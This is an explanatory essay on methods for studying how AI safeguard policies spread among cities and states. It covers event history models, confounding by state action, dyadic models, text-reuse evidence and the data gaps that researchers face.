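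The method is event history analysis, which was rare in political science when *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) used it to study why American states adopted lotteries. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at either a state's own traits or what its neighbors did, but Berry and Berry put both into one model.

To use the method on cities, a researcher builds a table with one row for each city in each period, such as a month. The row records whether the city adopted the policy that month and what its circumstances were. A city's rows stop once it adopts, and the cities still in the table in a given month are the "risk set". The model then estimates the hazard, the chance that a city in the risk set adopts that month:

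$$\ln\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}}=\alpha_t+\beta N_{i,t-1}+\gamma X_{i,t-1}+\delta S_{it}$$

- $h_{it}$ is the hazard for city *i* in month *t*. The left side is the log-odds of adoption, which keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1.
- $\alpha_t$ is a baseline for each month. It absorbs anything that affects every city equally, such as a national scandal.
- $N_{i,t-1}$ is the number of neighbors that had adopted by the month before. Using the earlier month ensures that the neighbors acted first.
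- $X_{i,t-1}$ stands for local traits, such as population, income and politics, and γ for their effects.
- $S_{it}$ is 1 if the state has acted, for example by passing a mandate or a ban, and 0 if it hasn't. Its effect is δ.

Diffusion researchers care most about β. Each additional neighbor multiplies the odds of adoption by $e^{\beta}$, so if β is 0.4, one more neighbor raises the odds by about 49%.

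Berry and Berry used a slightly different curve, a probit. Their data covered the 48 contiguous states from 1964 to 1986, and a state adopted a lottery in about 3% of the 857 rows. Neighbors still mattered after Berry and Berry controlled for a state's finances, income, religion, party politics and election calendar. Their estimate implies that if a state had a 3% chance of adopting in a given year, one more neighbor with a lottery would raise that chance to about 5.4%.

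Berry and Berry give three reasons why a neighbor's lottery might lead a state to adopt its own. It provides information about how lotteries work (learning), makes a lottery easier to justify to voters (closer to emulation), and draws ticket buyers across the border (competition). All three would make the coefficient positive, so we can't use it to tell them apart. Lutter, in *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964*, later analyzed the same policy up to 2007 and found that both regional competition and social legitimacy influenced adoption.

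*Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) reviewed 114 studies and found that researchers used different indicators for the same mechanism and the same indicator for different mechanisms. The same evidence can therefore count as learning in one study and emulation in another. Gilardi (2016) concluded that researchers in many areas had established that diffusion is real but had found it difficult to get beyond this basic finding.

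### When cities act alike because they are alike

A researcher has to show that cities influence each other before asking why. Cities may act alike because they are similar or because they are reacting to the same event. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* describes American and Chinese cities that face similar problems and reach similar answers on AI, which they could do independently.

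An invented example shows how a neighbor effect can mislead. Suppose 1,000 cities have contracts for license-plate readers. Of the 400 with a neighbor that has canceled, 22 (5.5%) cancel the next month. Of the 600 without such a neighbor, 12 (2%) cancel. Cancellation appears to spread between neighbors, but splitting the cities by whether their governor has acted against the cameras could show otherwise.

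| | A neighbor canceled | No neighbor canceled |
|---|---|---|
| Governor acted | 21 of 300 (7%) | 7 of 100 (7%) |
| Governor did not act | 1 of 100 (1%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| All cities | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |

The neighbor effect disappears because cities cancel at a rate of 7% where the governor has acted and 1% elsewhere, whether or not their neighbors cancel. The first comparison was misleading because three-quarters of the cities with a canceling neighbor were in states where the governor had acted, compared with a sixth of the others. Leaving *S* out of the equation gives a β of about 1.05, which nearly triples the odds, while including it gives a β of zero.

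The best estimate of the neighbor effect is zero, but it rests on only 34 cancellations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.3 times the odds of cancellation, so a neighbor's example might still double those odds.

Controlling for the governor can also hide the influence of cities on one another. If a dozen cities cancel and the governor acts because of them, those cities have influenced the rest of the state, but the model attributes the whole effect to the governor. Dates help separate the two effects. Texas's governor acted at the end of August 2026, when cancellations were already surging, so a researcher should set *S* to 1 for Texas cities only from then on and look separately at what persuaded the governor.

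The monthly baseline accounts for news that affects every city equally, but not for news that matters more in some places. Reports that immigration agents were getting Flock data probably worried liberal cities most, and liberal cities are often near each other. A researcher can include each city's politics in *X*, or study cities near a state line, where a neighboring city may be under a different governor.

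### What would favor each mechanism

If a neighbor effect survives these checks, the next step is to look for patterns that one mechanism predicts better than the others.

| Mechanism | Observation in its favor | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Adoptions rise after a published evaluation finds good results, and fall after one finds bad results | Publicity from the evaluation, whatever it found |
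| Emulation | Adoptions follow a prestigious city's, before anyone has results | The prestigious city's text saves drafting time |
| Competition | Cities act soon after rivals for the same firms, even distant ones, and mainly on rules that affect firms | Rival cities are often similar and have similar problems |
| Coercion | Adoptions cluster around a mandate's deadline, among the governments it covers | The scandal that led to the mandate |

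Bad results are more useful than good ones for distinguishing learning from emulation, because good results and prestige often go together. The state comptroller's critical audit of New York City's hiring law could have been a test, because it should deter cities that learn and hardly affect cities that emulate. But other cities don't seem to have copied the law even before the audit, so there are few adoptions to compare.

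Coercion is the easiest mechanism to test, because a mandate has a date and a list of the bodies it covers. Britain's algorithm transparency standard, for example, became compulsory for central departments in 2024, but not for councils. A researcher could compare how many records each group published before and after that change. If departments' records jumped and councils' didn't, the mandate would be a better explanation than national news, which reached both groups. The researcher would still have to allow for departments adopting more AI than councils over the same period.

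### Comparing pairs of cities

Some researchers study which other cities a city follows rather than whether it adopts a policy. They use pairwise, or dyadic, models, in which each row of data pairs a possible follower with a possible leader in a given period. The outcome is whether the follower's policy moved closer to the leader's.

This lets a researcher account for whether the two cities belong to the same network, compete for the same firms or have similar budgets, and for how well the leader's policy worked. If cities follow successful leaders more than famous ones, that favors learning as the explanation.

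However, Boehmke's *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* shows that the usual version of the model can indicate emulation where there is none, because later adopters seem to follow early ones even when acting independently.

Suppose all five of a state's large cities have an AI policy, but only one of its six small cities does. A second small city then adopts a policy for reasons of its own. This brings its policy closer to those of all five large cities but only one of the other five small ones, so in the model, cities will appear to follow large ones. Boehmke's fix is to count only pairs in which the follower has an opportunity to emulate, which leaves the five large cities and the one small city that already had policies. The new adopter moved toward all six, so size no longer seems to matter.

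The fix doesn't account for common causes. If a governor's order pushes two cities to act a month apart, the second still appears to follow the first. Pairwise data can also look more informative than they are. The 1,000 cities in the license-plate example form 999,000 ordered pairs, but the data include only 34 cancellations.

### What copied text adds

Matching text is better evidence of contact than matching dates, because two cities are far more likely to act in the same month by chance than to independently write the same long paragraph.

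*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions for text from three model bills. The human resources company Workday reportedly wrote one, the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, wrote another, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) wrote the third. The study compared sentences of at least ten words and gave a pair a higher score if fewer changes would turn one into the other. It called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more.

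They found 12 matches for the Lawyers' Committee's model, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's, so at most 1.4% of the bills matched any of the three. Copying from other sources may be more common, but *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper on more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025, also found that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state was common.

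Pham and colleagues' cutoff affects their results. It excluded a Connecticut bill that a news investigation had linked to Workday's model. But their search found an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had missed.

The dates also make it hard to tell who copied whom. Four of the bills that match the Lawyers' Committee's model were introduced in 2023, but the group didn't release the model until December of that year. Some of the model's text may have come from earlier bills, or the model and the bills may share an older source. The researchers used each bill's latest version, so legislators may also have added the matching text after the model came out.

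Matches with Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, after press coverage of the company's role. The 2025 data stop in mid-April, but matches with the Lawyers' Committee's model rose from three to five over the same period, so the missing months probably don't fully explain the drop. Pham and colleagues think the coverage and the campaign against the model may have contributed. If so, legislators were reacting to the model's reputation, since few of them could have known how such a law worked in practice.

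Citations can reveal influence that isn't visible in the wording. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* traced the sources cited in AI guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Twenty-one of the 36 documents cited another state, for a total of 61 citations. Only eight of those citations acknowledged taking something specific. Wisconsin, for example, described material as "borrowed from" Washington State. The other 53 were footnotes, reference-list entries or suggested resources.

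Much of the similarity came from shared sources. Twenty-eight of the 36 cited the nonprofit initiative TeachAI, and Wyoming used its template word for word. The study counted 6,239 ten-word runs shared with TeachAI's guidance, but these runs can overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words adds 91 to the count. States in the same region did not cite more similar sources than states in different regions. A model that included only influence between neighbors would not have detected TeachAI's influence.

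The study also tested whether differences between states explained the differences between their documents. A state's wealth, partisanship and student population mostly did not predict which topics its guidance covered. The clear exception was the share of Native students, which had a median of 10.3% of enrollment in states whose guidance discussed tribal communities and 0.4% elsewhere. With only 36 documents, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

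Text methods are of little use for cancellations. A motion to end a Flock contract may be one sentence long, and two councils could write the same sentence independently.

### Studies of AI laws in states and countries

The study closest to an event history of AI safeguards covers American states. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, used a logistic model like the one above. Their data included 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. They tested whether a state was more likely to adopt an AI law after a bordering state had done so, and whether it followed states with similar politics.

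Neither effect was statistically significant. States were less likely to act when unemployment or inflation was high. There was weaker evidence that states with larger economies, or with Democrats in full control, were more likely to act. The inflation result is shaky because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the result rests on only a few values.

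States may still influence each other even though the study found no neighbor effect. A related model in its supplementary materials, which looks at how far AI bills advanced, estimates the neighbor effect at −0.494, with a standard error of 0.551. If these are log-odds, as in the main model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 times the odds. That range includes an increase as large as the 58% that the smoking study found for emulation.

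The study also offers little evidence about safeguards in particular. Its adoption model combines consumer protections with laws that promote the AI industry, and states might copy one kind but not the other. The data end in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

Later research has also focused on states. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* examines what led states to introduce AI bills from January 2023 to October 2025. A companion article, *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills*, uses state traits such as income, poverty and human capital to study which bills pass.

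*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) coded 74 national AI strategies by their goals, methods and principles. Of these, 71 include support for AI research and 68 include ethical AI use, but countries differ more on human rights goals and public participation. Similarly, American city policies share principles more than specific bans.

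Faveri and Bhasin measured whether strategies became more alike, not whether countries influenced each other. They warn that governments may have responded independently at the same time. The most widely shared goals are the least useful for testing influence, because if 71 of 74 countries have a goal, only three are left for studying why a country might lack it.

### The missing data on cities

For an event history of city safeguards, researchers would need to choose a sample of cities before knowing which had adopted any. To estimate the rate of adoption at a given time, they would need to know which cities could have adopted a safeguard but hadn't yet. Most existing lists leave out this comparison group. The Institute for Justice's database, for example, records governments that left Flock but not the thousands that stayed.

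For each city and month, the dataset should record:

- which AI systems staff were using, including free accounts where possible;
- which safeguards the city had, with their full text and any later changes or repeals;
- when the council or staff considered a safeguard, and whether they adopted, postponed or rejected it;
- what neighbors, firms' alternative locations and admired cities had done;
- when evaluations, scandals and state laws or grants appeared;
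- which networks the city belonged to, and where its senior staff had worked before.

Evidence about cities that considered a safeguard and rejected it is especially important for telling the mechanisms apart. If 2% of cities adopt a safeguard each year, perhaps 4% considered it and half of those adopted it, which would mean that few councils discuss the safeguard at all. Or perhaps 20% considered it and a tenth of those adopted it, which would mean that most councils that discuss it turn it down. The mechanisms may also work at different stages. For example, a famous city's adoption could put a rule on many agendas and bad results elsewhere could then lead councils to reject it, but a list of adoptions would show neither effect.

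Council agendas, minutes and withdrawn drafts would provide much of this information, but they are scattered across thousands of websites. Collecting documents on this scale is possible. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses 3.7 million Chinese policy documents and government work reports to identify 115,679 policies and trace where they began and how they spread.

Documents rarely record motives, so researchers would also need case studies. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, argues that qualitative methods can help identify diffusion and tell its mechanisms apart. For instance, a staff memo that compares how two cities' vendor reviews turned out would be evidence of learning, while one that lists only which cities have a policy would point toward emulation.

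Interviews should take place soon after the decision, because Berry and Berry warn that the officials responsible may leave or misremember. Researchers should also talk to several people in each city, since Johnson and colleagues found in their interviews that staff in the same city could disagree even about whether it had ever bought AI.
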